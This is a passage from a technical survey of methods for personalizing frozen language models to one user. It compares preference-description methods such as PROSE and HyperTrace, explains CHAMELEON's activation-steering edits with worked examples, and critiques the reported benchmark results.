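| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference, inferred from early edits and used for everything | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Five relevant past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, merging five preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

The single preference made summaries worse than no preference, probably because GPT-4 applied the style of one kind of document to the others. People's preferences rarely vary as much as this simulated user's, but many people write differently to a friend than to a manager, so a profile needs to include when each preference applies.

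CIPHER's descriptions could also be vague or wrong. For film reviews, the simulated user wanted direct, concise text in question-and-answer form. After 12 documents, CIPHER's description was "straightforward, clear, and concise", which would suit almost any user. By document 199, the description included the question-and-answer format, but also "whimsical clarity", which was not part of the user's preference.

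### Refining and checking the description

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz et al., 2025) introduces PROSE, a method meant to make such descriptions more precise. PROSE learns from texts the user wrote alone, so a model's first draft doesn't influence the evidence.

PROSE has the model write its own version of a user's text, compare the two versions and revise its description of the user's writing to reduce the difference. The model then writes a new version from the revised description, and repeats this up to five times. Suppose the first description of Ana's emails is "writes casually". The model's draft is chatty and opens with a greeting, but Ana's email has no greeting and ends with a question, so the model adds both features to the description.

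The second stage checks for features that belong to only one text. PROSE splits the description into parts, and the model rates, from −2 to 2, how well each of the user's relevant earlier texts supports each part. If Ana's other emails all begin with "Hi", "no greeting" gets a low average score and PROSE removes it.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE on summaries and emails with four frozen models, giving each model five texts per user. GPT-4o played the users, who had hidden preferences such as "be sharply critical". An LLM judge (a language model that rates answers in place of a person) scored how clearly each output showed those preferences, again from −2 to 2.

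| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 |
| CIPHER's description, from one retrieved preference | 0.14 |
| A description from CIPHER's simpler procedure, but with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 |
| PROSE's description, without the final check | 1.02 |
| PROSE's description | 1.07 |
| The user's past texts | 1.37 |
| PROSE's description and the past texts | 1.49 |
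| The true preferences | 1.83 |

PROSE beat CIPHER by 0.93 points, but 0.60 of that came from better prompts. Repeated refinement accounted for most of the rest. The final check added only 0.05, because most of the parts it removed had little effect on the output.

Past texts alone worked better than PROSE's description alone for every model except GPT-4o, which scored 1.35 with the description and 1.32 with the texts. With that model, past texts were better at conveying an overall format, such as "write in the style of a tweet", while descriptions were better at conveying tone. This may be why the combination did best. Sixteen people who compared outputs for four of the preference sets chose the combination over past texts alone 69.4 percent of the time. They were judging how well the outputs fit invented users, not themselves.

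### Treating insights as hypotheses

A description can sound plausible and still be wrong, so some methods keep several candidate insights and score them. *HyPerAlign* (Gârbacea and Tan, 2025) uses a tool called HypoGenic to propose up to ten hypotheses about an author from a few texts. HypoGenic scores each hypothesis by its accuracy on the training examples, and divides further trials between hypotheses with high scores and those with few trials. *HyPerAlign* then puts the best hypotheses in the prompt of a frozen model.

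In one of their examples, the user had written two jokey emails to lab mates about ice cream. The hypotheses covered slang, exclamation marks and humor, and one quoted the line "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone!" as evidence. Using these hypotheses, Mistral 7B wrote a Thanksgiving invitation that matched the general tone, with words like "peeps" and "y'all". But it treated a single joke as a habit, repeating the ice cream line word for word, and the invitation was far longer than either of the user's emails.

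Gârbacea and Tan compared the method with DITTO, which fine-tunes a separate Mistral 7B for each author. Given about seven texts per author, GPT-4 with hypotheses won 97 percent of comparisons on emails and blog posts and 55 percent on news articles. But GPT-4 is a much stronger model than Mistral 7B. When Mistral 7B used the hypotheses, it won 67 percent in both cases. The LLM judge also used the same hypotheses as grading criteria, which favored texts written with them.

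HyperTrace uses later behavior to score its hypotheses. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, keep five hypotheses about what the user wants in the current conversation and give each a weight. When the user picks one of several answers, the system updates the weights:

$$P(a \mid h) = \frac{e^{U_h(a)}}{\sum_j e^{U_h(j)}}, \qquad w_{\text{new}}(h) \propto w_{\text{old}}(h)\,P(a \mid h)$$

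Here *U_h(a)* is a language model's estimate of how useful answer *a* would be to someone who fits hypothesis *h*, and *P(a | h)* is the resulting chance that this person would choose it. With two answers, the formula for *P(a | h)* is the Bradley-Terry formula. The sign ∝ means that the system rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "wants short practical answers" and "wants full explanations", each with a weight of 0.5. Ana picks a short answer over a long one. The model rates the short answer's usefulness at 2 and the long one's at 1 under the first hypothesis, and the reverse under the second. Her choice had a probability of 0.73 under the first and 0.27 under the second, and these become the new weights. If she makes the same choice again, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. The second hypothesis stays available in case her later choices support it.

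HyperTrace also rewrites hypotheses as evidence comes in, merges those that are nearly identical and proposes new ones to fill the gaps. When a conversation ends, it updates a long-term store, in which each hypothesis has topic labels:

$$p_{\text{new}}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{old}}(h) + \alpha\,w(h), \qquad \alpha = (1-e^{-n})\sqrt{1-H}$$

Here, *n* is the number of turns that carried evidence, and *H* measures how evenly the weights are spread, from 0 when one hypothesis has all the weight to 1 when all are equal. A conversation with only one turn that carried evidence has an α of at most 0.63, and a conversation that leaves all the hypotheses equally likely has no effect.

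The main test used two datasets with 50 users each: PRISM, which records the choices of real people, and PersonaMem-v2, whose users are simulated. The task was to predict which answer the user would choose, and the table gives average accuracy after 20 turns. All four methods used GPT-5.

| Method | PRISM | PersonaMem-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five similar past interactions in the prompt | 0.469 | 0.279 |
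| HyPerAlign, adapted to this task | 0.496 | 0.290 |
| A running summary of up to ten points | 0.544 | 0.304 |
| HyperTrace | 0.614 | 0.377 |

On PRISM, HyperTrace's accuracy was about 0.39 at the first turn. Much of the improvement depended on ignoring uninformative turns. HyperTrace skipped 49 percent of turns, such as greetings or choices where one answer was just better. Its accuracy was only 0.505 without this filter and 0.549 without the long-term store.

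HyperTrace needs records of the user choosing between answers, which few histories contain. Such choices are closer to ordinary preference labels than old posts or emails are. The method can work with fewer choices. When Shen and colleagues withheld 80 percent of them from a scaled-down version of HyperTrace, its accuracy fell from 0.588 to 0.557.

### When the insight writer itself is trained

In all the methods so far, both the model that writes the insights and the model that answers are frozen. Three other methods train the model that writes the insights, so only the answering model avoids fine-tuning.

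In *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) trained small models, called "preference agents", to write rules for a large model. To produce the training data, the large model wrote a text without information about the user, compared it with the user's real text, and wrote rules that would make the two match. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to write such rules from the task alone. For a new task, the small model writes the rules and the frozen large model follows them.

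The researchers tested the agents on emails, product reviews and articles from *The New Yorker*. For the articles, the target was the style of the magazine, which has many writers. An LLM judge preferred the agents' results to those of the large model with a few examples in its prompt 62 percent of the time, and human raters preferred them 73 percent of the time. The LLM judge also preferred the agents to a Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to write the texts directly 84 percent of the time, and human raters did so 92 percent of the time. Raters complained that the fine-tuned model often made up important information.

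Preference agents learn from the user's own texts. Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead trained one profile writer on many people's histories, without task labels, in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*. Their method, BUMP, hides one of a user's records and has Qwen3-4B write a profile from the 15 records before it. A frozen LLM judge then uses the profile to rank the hidden record against other users' records, and uses the hidden record to rank the profile against other users' profiles. Reinforcement learning rewards profiles when the judge ranks the correct record and the correct profile highly, and penalizes length.

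The second task discourages generic text. A profile such as "enjoys thoughtful films" might help the judge recognize Ana's next film, but it would fit many other people equally well. BUMP+, a stronger version, makes this task harder by using profiles of people with similar histories.

*POPI* (2025) also trains a shared writer by reinforcement learning, but rewards summaries that help a model fit known user preferences. Frozen models, including commercial ones, can then use the summaries.

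### Do insights work better than the records?

Ju and colleagues compared BUMP+ with raw history on six LaMP tasks, three of which are shown below. They fine-tuned the model that reads the profiles on LaMP's correct answers and split the data by time, so the scores are much higher than those of the frozen models described earlier.

| Text about the user | Movie tagging, accuracy | Product rating, MAE (lower is better) | Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-1 |
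|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 0.252 | 0.511 |
| Profile by Qwen3-4B, without special training | 71.3% | 0.236 | 0.520 |
| Profile by Gemini 3 Pro | 88.0% | 0.222 | 0.526 |
| Profile by BUMP+ | 89.9% | 0.214 | 0.536 |
| The 15 latest records | 88.8% | 0.211 | 0.542 |

Every profile helped, but profiles clearly beat the raw history only in movie tagging. Across the six tasks and 11 measures, profiles from models without special training beat the raw history only once. Training closed most of the gap, but the raw history still beat BUMP+ on nine measures. The main advantage of a good profile here is that it can replace a longer prompt with little loss of quality.

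*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same substitution on real shopping behavior. Its benchmark contains 5,648 sessions from a video platform with a shop. For each session, the model receives a vague early search, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), the person's past views and purchases, and about 14 products they looked at during the session. It must work out which one they bought.

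For 500 sessions, GPT-5.2 turned the search and the earlier history into a list of preferences without seeing the products on offer. This list replaced the raw history. Each score is how often a model ranked the purchased product first.

| Model making the choice | Raw history | Extracted preferences | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 22.9% | 24.8% | +1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.2% | 24.4% | +1.2 |
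| GPT-5.2 | 25.4% | 25.3% | −0.1 |

The first two models gained about ten and six correct purchases, respectively, out of 500. These gains may come partly from GPT-5.2, a stronger model, having read the history for them. GPT-5.2 gained nothing from its own notes.

The extracted preferences did help in a simpler test, a choice between the purchased product and one alternative, where they raised accuracy from 67 percent with the search alone to 81 percent. But raw history also helps in that kind of test, raising GPT-5.2's accuracy from 70.8 to 83.1 percent. In the harder task, 60 past records raised GPT-5.2's score by only 1.8 points over no history, so even a perfect summary had little benefit to preserve. The difficulty may lie in applying what the history reveals to a choice between similar products.

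Using the history to clarify the request did help a little. When GPT-4.1 drew on relevant past records to rewrite the vague search, the share of purchases ranked first rose by an average of 1.7 points across eight models.

### What a summary can lose

A summary works best when many records point to one preference that applies widely, as with Ana and quiet products. It is a poor substitute for the raw history when exact wording matters. BUMP+ scored lower than raw history on headlines, paper titles and tweets, and Ju and colleagues point out that a profile removes the phrases that raise ROUGE scores. ROUGE exaggerates this loss, but someone's habitual phrases are also part of their voice. Storing a few of them in the profile would help, although the ice cream email shows how easily a model can overuse them.

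A profile written in advance can also omit details that matter later. It may include "likes natural skincare" but not the one ingredient the person always avoids, which may decide their next purchase. If the system keeps the original records, it can look up such details when a query requires them.

Some histories also contain little to summarize. Gârbacea and Tan tried their method on a business reporter whose articles were purely factual. The hypotheses included a formal tone, frequent statistics and a focus on revenue and profits, which would describe most business reporters. A longer profile of such a user would probably add little about the person beyond more features of the genre.

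A summary can also preserve too much. In one PersonaMem-v2 case, the simulated user did not want the system to remember an interest in classic African literature. HyperTrace correctly inferred that it shouldn't assume this interest, but it also inferred a taste for postcolonial literature from the same turn. That second insight entered the long-term profile, where it still suggested the interest the user had wanted removed.

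## How does CHAMELEON turn self-generated insights into personalized output?

The insight methods described so far put a written description of the user in the prompt. CHAMELEON also uses the description to produce practice answers, some tailored to the user and some generic. It compares the model's hidden states for the two kinds of answer to compute a personal direction and a neutral one. When the user asks something new, CHAMELEON strengthens the personal direction inside the model and removes the neutral one.

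### ALIGNEZ did this for general preferences

The four University of Wisconsin-Madison researchers who developed CHAMELEON had already used this technique to make models more helpful to users in general. *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) applied the earlier method, called ALIGNEZ, to base models, which can continue a text but haven't yet been trained to follow instructions.

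1. For each query, the base model describes how a helpful assistant would answer, and how a "malicious and useless assistant" would.
2. The model writes one answer from each description, which gives a preference pair.
3. ALIGNEZ computes a helpful direction and a harmful direction from the hidden states for these answers.
4. While the model answers real queries, ALIGNEZ removes the harmful direction from its hidden states and strengthens the helpful one.

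Adila and colleagues tested three base models on six sets of questions. GPT-4 compared the steered answers with the unsteered ones, and the results were measured by net win, the percentage of comparisons the steered answers won minus the percentage they lost. They report that ALIGNEZ closed 31.6 percent of the gap between the base models and the versions developers had tuned in the usual way.

The effect was small in absolute terms. The average net win across the 18 combinations of model and question set was about 2.4 points, and in two combinations the steered model did worse than the unsteered one. A small gain could still close much of the gap between a base model and its tuned version when that gap was small. On the MT-Bench questions, for example, the tuned version of Llama 3 beat its base model by only 3.5 points, so a gain of 1.3 points closed 37 percent of the gap.

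When GPT-4 judged five aspects of each answer, ALIGNEZ gained an average of 4.9 points on helpfulness but only 1.6 on engagement. Adila and colleagues concluded that the method does less for style, which is a large part of what individual users differ on. They also trained a simple classifier to tell helpful answers from harmful ones, and ALIGNEZ generally helped more where the classifier did well, so the method seems to need pairs that clearly differ. Personalized and neutral answers usually differ much less than helpful and harmful ones, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report a similar check for CHAMELEON.

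### Choosing the history

CHAMELEON begins by selecting a few of the user's records, up to ten per person in the setup that Zhang and colleagues describe. An embedding model turns each record into a vector. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions along which these vectors vary most, called the principal components. CHAMELEON keeps the records that lie farthest out along them:

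$$z_i = e_i W, \qquad \text{keep the } k \text{ records with the largest } \lVert z_i \rVert$$

Here *e_i* is the vector for record *i*, and the columns of *W* are the top *k* principal components. The number of records is also *k*.

Suppose, for simplicity, that CHAMELEON uses one component and keeps two of Ana's six films. The component runs from light comedies to grim dramas, and her films lie at −3, −2, 0, 0, 1 and 4. CHAMELEON keeps the films at 4 and −3, her grimmest drama and her lightest comedy.

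This selection takes little compute, and CHAMELEON can do it once per user because it doesn't depend on the query. Extreme records show the range of someone's tastes but may not show much about what is typical. If most of Ana's films lie near the middle and she tags nearly all of them "thought-provoking", the selection could miss her most common habit.

Zhang and colleagues chose PCA because they expected trained selectors to work poorly with short histories and rapidly changing preferences. They didn't compare it with selecting records at random, by recency or by relevance to the query.

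### From a pair of insights to a pair of answers

The model next writes two insights, one personal and one neutral. For the personal one, it receives the selected records and the instruction "Conclude the user's characteristics and preference." For the neutral one, it receives instructions to ignore the user's history and "Conclude the style of your answer."

The model then answers each query twice, once with each insight. Both prompts contain the same history, query and list of tags, and both begin with an instruction for the model to suppose it is the user. They differ in what follows this instruction, as in this example with invented insights and answers.

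| | Personalized answer | Neutral answer |
|---|---|---|
| Role in the prompt | "a helpfully personalized assistant" | "a generic and impersonal assistant" |
| Insight in the prompt | Prefers tags about a film's ideas over tags about its genre | Picks the tag that best fits the plot |
| Query | "An android asks a court to declare her a person" | The same |
| Answer | thought-provoking | sci-fi |

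This produces a preference pair without human labeling. CHAMELEON discards any pair whose two answers are identical. It joins each remaining answer to the user's history, runs the combined text through the model and records the hidden states.

The procedure never compares the personalized answer with what the user chose. If the model wrongly infers that Ana dislikes science fiction, the mistake carries into the insight, then the answers and finally the direction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CHAMELEON depends on how well the model understands the user, and they warn that hateful or biased material in a history could steer the model toward toxic answers.

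The two answers can also differ in ways unrelated to the user's taste. In the paper's illustration, the personalized tag is "Action" and the neutral one is "Crime". But "crime" isn't one of LaMP's 15 tags, so this pair also contrasts a valid answer with an invalid one. Steering based on many such pairs could raise accuracy just by making the model choose from the listed tags.

### The personal direction

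CHAMELEON finds the personal direction by singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of breaking a matrix into its main components. At each layer, it stacks the hidden states for the *K* personalized texts as the rows of a matrix and takes the top right singular vector. This is the direction of length 1 along which the hidden states are largest overall:

$$\theta^P = \underset{\lVert v \rVert = 1}{\arg\max} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} (h_i^P \cdot v)^2$$

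Here *h_i^P* is the hidden state for personalized text *i*, and the dot product measures how far it extends along *v*.

The formula uses only the personalized texts and doesn't subtract their average, so the personal direction may mostly reflect what they share with the neutral texts. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The personalized texts give (10, 1), (10, 2) and (10, 3), and the neutral texts give (10, −1), (10, −2) and (10, −3). The two groups differ only in the second number, yet the formula gives a personal direction of about (0.98, 0.20), which points almost entirely along the first. In a real model, the shared part could be the film descriptions or the request for a single tag, and strengthening it wouldn't make an answer much more personal.

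### The neutral direction

For the neutral direction, CHAMELEON uses contrast-consistent search (CCS), a technique that researchers first developed to find what a model treats as true without labelled examples. It fits a probe, a very small classifier that turns a hidden state *h* into a number between 0 and 1:

$$g(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

As before, σ is the logistic function. The probe learns the vector θ and the offset *b* by minimizing this loss over the *K* pairs:

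$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big( \underbrace{\big[g(h_i^N) - (1 - g(h_i^P))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{g(h_i^N),\, g(h_i^P)\}}_{\text{confidence}} \Big)$$

Here *h_i^N* and *h_i^P* are the hidden states for the neutral and the personalized text in pair *i*. The consistency term is zero when the probe's two outputs add up to 1. The confidence term is zero when one of them is 0. Minimizing both terms trains the probe to output 1 for one text in each pair and 0 for the other.

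| Output for neutral text | Output for personalized text | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first and last rows have the same loss because the formula doesn't specify which text should get the 1. CHAMELEON could supply these labels, since it generates each text for a known role. But Zhang and colleagues worried that an ordinary classifier trained on them would fit the noise in the self-generated data.

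The drawback is that the probe can learn any feature that separates the pairs, such as length if the personalized answers are usually longer than the neutral ones.

CHAMELEON uses the learned vector θ as the neutral direction, θ^N. Zhang and colleagues found that combining SVD and CCS worked better than using either method for both directions.

Fitting a probe is a form of training, although the paper describes the method as working "without any training". For ALIGNEZ, Adila and colleagues trained each probe for 1,000 passes over the pairs, repeated this ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss. This is a far smaller job than fine-tuning. A hidden state in Mistral-7B has 4,096 numbers, so a probe for one layer has 4,097 weights, and the model's own seven billion weights don't change.

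### The two edits

CHAMELEON edits only the layers where the probes have the lowest loss, since personalized and neutral texts are easiest to tell apart there. ALIGNEZ sorts the layers by loss and adds them one by one until the running average rises sharply.

In each chosen layer, CHAMELEON edits the output of the layer's own multilayer perceptron. Call this output *x*. The first edit is a boost, which adds a second copy of whatever *x* already contains along the personal direction:

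$$x' = x + \frac{x \cdot \theta^P}{\theta^P \cdot \theta^P}\,\theta^P$$

The other edit is a removal, which deletes whatever the result contains along the neutral direction:

$$x'' = x' - \frac{x' \cdot \theta^N}{\theta^N \cdot \theta^N}\,\theta^N$$

A small example shows how the edits interact. Let *x* be (3, 1), the personal direction be (1, 0), and the neutral direction be (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, so the denominators equal 1.

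1. For the boost, *x* · θ^P is 3. Adding 3 × (1, 0) gives *x′* = (6, 1).
2. For the removal, *x′* · θ^N is 6 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 4.4. Subtracting 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (2.64, 3.52), gives *x″* = (3.36, −2.52).

The boost doubled the personal component from 3 to 6, but the removal cut it back to 3.36. Only 0.36 of the 3 units that the boost added are left. This happens because the two directions overlap, so deleting one also deletes part of the other. For directions of length 1, the final personal component is

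$$(2 - c^2)\,a - c\,b$$

where *a* and *b* are the components of the original *x* along the personal and the neutral direction, and *c* is the dot product of the two directions. If they are perpendicular, *c* is 0 and the full boost survives. If they are identical, nothing is left. Both directions come from the same set of practice answers, so they could well overlap. Zhang and colleagues don't report by how much.

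The next table applies the same edits to other starting points.

| Original *x* | After the boost | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (6, 1) | (3.36, −2.52) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| (−3, 1) | (−6, 1) | (−4.32, 3.24) |

In the second row, the boost does nothing, because it can only amplify a personal component that the layer's output already contains. In the third row, the output lies on the opposite side of zero, and the boost pushes it farther from zero. If Ana's taste corresponds to positive values, the output then matches her taste less. The boost also has no strength setting, because the length of θ^P cancels out of the formula. Adding a fixed vector instead would avoid all three limitations, but somebody would have to choose its sign and size.

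The removal has a similar peculiarity. The probe's vector marks the axis along which neutral and personalized texts differ. Deleting the component along this axis sets every output to zero on it, including any already at the personalized end, rather than moving outputs toward that end. The probe would therefore give every edited output the same value, σ(*b*). The removal may still help if the model's outputs usually lie toward the neutral end.

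ALIGNEZ makes the same two edits in the opposite order. The removal changes (3, 1) to (1.44, −1.08), and the boost then changes that to (2.88, −1.08). The boost puts back some of the component that the removal deleted, and in this example the personal component ends up slightly smaller than it started. Neither paper compares the two orders.

### The main experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested CHAMELEON on three LaMP tasks with two frozen models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Flan-T5 XXL. One baseline was the same model without the insights or the edits. They call it non-personalized, but its prompt contained the same selected records from the user's history, so it is a simple form of personalization. The other two baselines were an adapted LLM-REC, which uses summaries of the history, and ALOE, which uses supervised fine-tuning.

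| Model and measure | Plain | LLM-REC (adapted) | ALOE | CHAMELEON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B** | | | | |
| Movie tagging, accuracy | 0.198 | 0.262 | 0.307 | 0.396 |
| Movie tagging, F1 | 0.236 | 0.309 | 0.220 | 0.349 |
| Product rating, MAE (lower is better) | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.423 | 0.407 |
| Product rating, RMSE (lower is better) | 0.944 | 0.976 | 0.888 | 0.815 |
| Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-1 | 0.354 | 0.183 | 0.362 | 0.381 |
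| Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-L | 0.295 | 0.144 | 0.313 | 0.334 |
| **Flan-T5 XXL** | | | | |
| Movie tagging, accuracy | 0.238 | 0.214 | 0.333 | 0.420 |
| Movie tagging, F1 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.255 | 0.311 |
| Product rating, MAE (lower is better) | 0.456 | 0.798 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| Product rating, RMSE (lower is better) | 0.818 | 1.439 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
| Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-1 | 0.333 | 0.225 | 0.376 | 0.429 |
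| Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-L | 0.292 | 0.196 | 0.331 | 0.385 |

CHAMELEON had the best score on all 12 measures. With Mistral it doubled the plain model's accuracy at movie tagging, while its lead over ALOE on product ratings was only 0.016 stars.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a shared version of CHAMELEON, which pools the practice answers of 100 users and computes one pair of directions for all of them. They don't state which version produced these results, so it isn't clear how much the steering was tailored to each user. If they used the shared version, the edits were the same for everyone in a group, and anything specific to one user came from the prompt.

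### Where the 40 percent comes from

The paper's main claim is that CHAMELEON improves on instruction-tuned models and two personalization methods by an average of 40 percent, which can be checked against the scores in the table. For MAE and RMSE, the gain is the percentage by which the error fell.

| Task | Average gain over plain | Over adapted LLM-REC | Over ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tagging | 77% | 68% | 34% |
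| Product rating | 14% | 33% | 7% |
| Tweet paraphrasing | 20% | 107% | 11% |
| All 12 scores | 37% | 69% | 17% |

The three overall figures average 41 percent, close to the headline figure. Most of the gain over the plain model comes from movie tagging, and without it the average falls from 37 to 17 percent. Relative gains are also largest where the baseline is weakest, and Mistral's plain accuracy was only 0.198.

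The comparison with LLM-REC raises the average most, but the adapted version of LLM-REC was a weak baseline. It did worse than the plain model on nine of the 12 scores. On tweets with Mistral, its ROUGE-1 was 0.183, about half the plain model's 0.354. Results this poor can't be used to judge how well prompting with summaries works in general.

### Was the plain model unusually weak?

Other researchers have tested Flan-T5 XXL on the same tasks and obtained much higher scores without steering. The table compares CHAMELEON's results with those of Salemi and colleagues and of *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*. The last row shows that paper's best method, a trained model that chooses among the answers produced with different retrievers.

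| Experiment with Flan-T5 XXL | Movie tagging, accuracy | Product rating, MAE (lower is better) | Tweets, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAMELEON paper, plain model with history | 0.238 | 0.456 | 0.333 |
| CHAMELEON paper, CHAMELEON | 0.420 | 0.400 | 0.429 |
| LaMP paper, no history | 0.365 | 0.344 | 0.453 |
| LaMP paper, retrieved history | 0.414 | 0.267 | 0.448 |
| Retrieval paper, no history | 0.359 | 0.308 | 0.449 |
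| Retrieval paper, trained selection | 0.430 | 0.264 | 0.461 |

In both other papers, Flan-T5 XXL with no information about the user did better on product ratings and tweets than CHAMELEON did. On movie tagging, CHAMELEON did about as well as simple retrieval.

The experiments aren't strictly comparable, because they used different prompts and perhaps different test examples, and the retrieval paper used the version of LaMP that splits the data by time. Even so, it is odd that the plain model in the CHAMELEON paper, which had the user's history, scored far below the same model without it. The long role-playing prompt may have lowered its score, or the records that PCA selected may not have been relevant enough to the query. Either way, some of CHAMELEON's gain may have come from recovering ability that the prompt had suppressed.

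This makes the lack of a retrieval baseline a serious weakness. BM25 and Contriever were already the standard methods on LaMP, and they need no training on the user's data. Zhang and colleagues argue that retrieval needs large, high-quality datasets that many users don't have, but the LaMP users in their tests had enough history to try retrieval.

ALOE also didn't represent fine-tuning well, because it was designed for conversations in which the model gradually learns about the user, while each LaMP query stands alone. CHAMELEON with Flan-T5 XXL got 33.3% of the movie tags right. Salemi and colleagues' fine-tuned FlanT5-base, a far smaller model, got 46.8% without seeing any of the user's records. The CHAMELEON paper also didn't test per-user adapters, the most direct way to tune a model to one person. CHAMELEON's lead over ALOE is therefore weak evidence that steering can match fine-tuning.

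### What do the edits contribute?

Zhang and colleagues also tested each edit alone, using Mistral on two of the tasks. The first column repeats the plain baseline for comparison.

| Measure | Plain | Boost only | Removal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tagging, accuracy | 0.198 | 0.356 | 0.346 | 0.396 |
| Movie tagging, F1 | 0.236 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.349 |
| Product rating, MAE (lower is better) | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.494 | 0.407 |
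| Product rating, RMSE (lower is better) | 0.944 | 0.900 | 1.005 | 0.815 |

Using both edits was best on every measure, so the removal doesn't simply cancel the boost, as it nearly does in the worked example. In movie tagging, the boost alone gave about 80 percent of the full gain in accuracy, and the removal alone gave about 75 percent. On product ratings, however, neither edit did much alone, and the removal alone increased the RMSE, but together they reduced the average error by 0.09 stars.

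The two single edits may have similar accuracy because both versions also had the insights in their prompts. Zhang and colleagues say that the plain model received the same prompt format and history as CHAMELEON, "excluding any insights", which suggests that CHAMELEON's prompts included them. If so, much of the gain in accuracy could have come from this extra text. A version with the insights in the prompt and no edits would have settled this, but the paper doesn't include one.

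That explanation doesn't fit the product ratings. If the insights had helped there, the single-edit versions should have improved too, but they barely did. The ratings are therefore the better evidence that the edits themselves can improve the output, though they come from one model on one task and the paper gives no margins of error.

### An independent test with per-user adapters

In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, a separate research group, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), provided one of the missing comparisons. They used CHAMELEON as a baseline for their own method, which estimates how fine-tuning would change the model's next-word predictions. They ran CHAMELEON on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and also trained a separate LoRA adapter for each user.

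They tested three LaMP writing tasks, with 50 users per task. For CHAMELEON, they took 20 records from each user's history and had the model write eight personalized and eight neutral answers. They computed separate directions for each user because sharing them across a group had improved results only marginally. They edited every layer and also found that SVD for the personal direction and CCS for the neutral one worked best. They trained each adapter on up to 50 of the user's records and gave the prompting baseline five excerpts of the user's writing. The scores are ROUGE-1.

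| Model and task | Excerpts in the prompt | Per-user LoRA | CHAMELEON |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | |
| Paper titles | 0.372 | 0.461 | 0.404 |
| Tweets | 0.337 | 0.388 | 0.360 |
| News headlines | 0.105 | 0.114 | 0.129 |
| Average | 0.271 | 0.321 | 0.298 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Paper titles | 0.283 | 0.382 | 0.396 |
| Tweets | 0.203 | 0.281 | 0.277 |
| News headlines | 0.109 | 0.115 | 0.127 |
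| Average | 0.198 | 0.259 | 0.267 |

CHAMELEON beat the excerpts in all six comparisons, by an average of 10 percent with Qwen and 35 percent with Llama. It beat the adapters in three comparisons and lost in three, averaging about 7 percent behind with Qwen and 3 percent ahead with Llama.

These results are more convincing than the original comparison with ALOE because the adapters learned from each user's own writing, and the researchers had no reason to make CHAMELEON look good when it was competing with their own method. Their method had the highest average with both models, 0.335 and 0.287.

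With 50 users per task, small differences such as that between 0.277 and 0.281 mean little. The adapters may also have been poorly suited to some tasks. On news headlines, they scored only slightly higher than the excerpts, although they had up to ten times as many records to learn from.

The test leaves two earlier questions open. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* doesn't report a version of CHAMELEON with the insights but without the edits, so it can't separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't describe choosing excerpts to suit each query, as a retriever would. CHAMELEON has now beaten two kinds of prompt that use a fixed set of records, but neither paper tests it against a prompt that uses the records most relevant to each query.

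## How else can a frozen model be steered toward one user?

CHAMELEON's edits amplify or delete a component that a hidden state already contains. Most other steering methods add a fixed vector instead:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the hidden state at a chosen layer, *v* is the steering vector, and α sets how strongly *v* is applied. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain *v*. Usually it is the difference between two sets of hidden states, so it captures how the two kinds of text that produced them differ.

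### Adding compared with projecting

In the earlier CHAMELEON example, the personal direction was (1, 0). The table compares CHAMELEON's boost with adding that direction at a strength of 2.

| Original hidden state | After CHAMELEON's boost | After adding 2*v* |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (6, 1) | (5, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (−3, 1) | (−6, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Addition moves every state the same distance toward the user's taste, even if the state starts at zero or on the opposite side. A negative α moves states away from the user's taste.

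### StyleVector subtracts neutral text from the user's own

*Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced StyleVector, which compares what a user wrote with what a model would have written in the same situation.

1. For each record, GPT-3.5 responds to the same input as the user did. If Ana once wrote a headline for an article, GPT-3.5 writes another.
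2. The model to be steered reads the article with Ana's headline, then with the neutral one.
3. The average difference between the hidden states becomes Ana's vector.
4. When the model writes something new for Ana, the system adds the vector at one layer for every token.

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\big]$$

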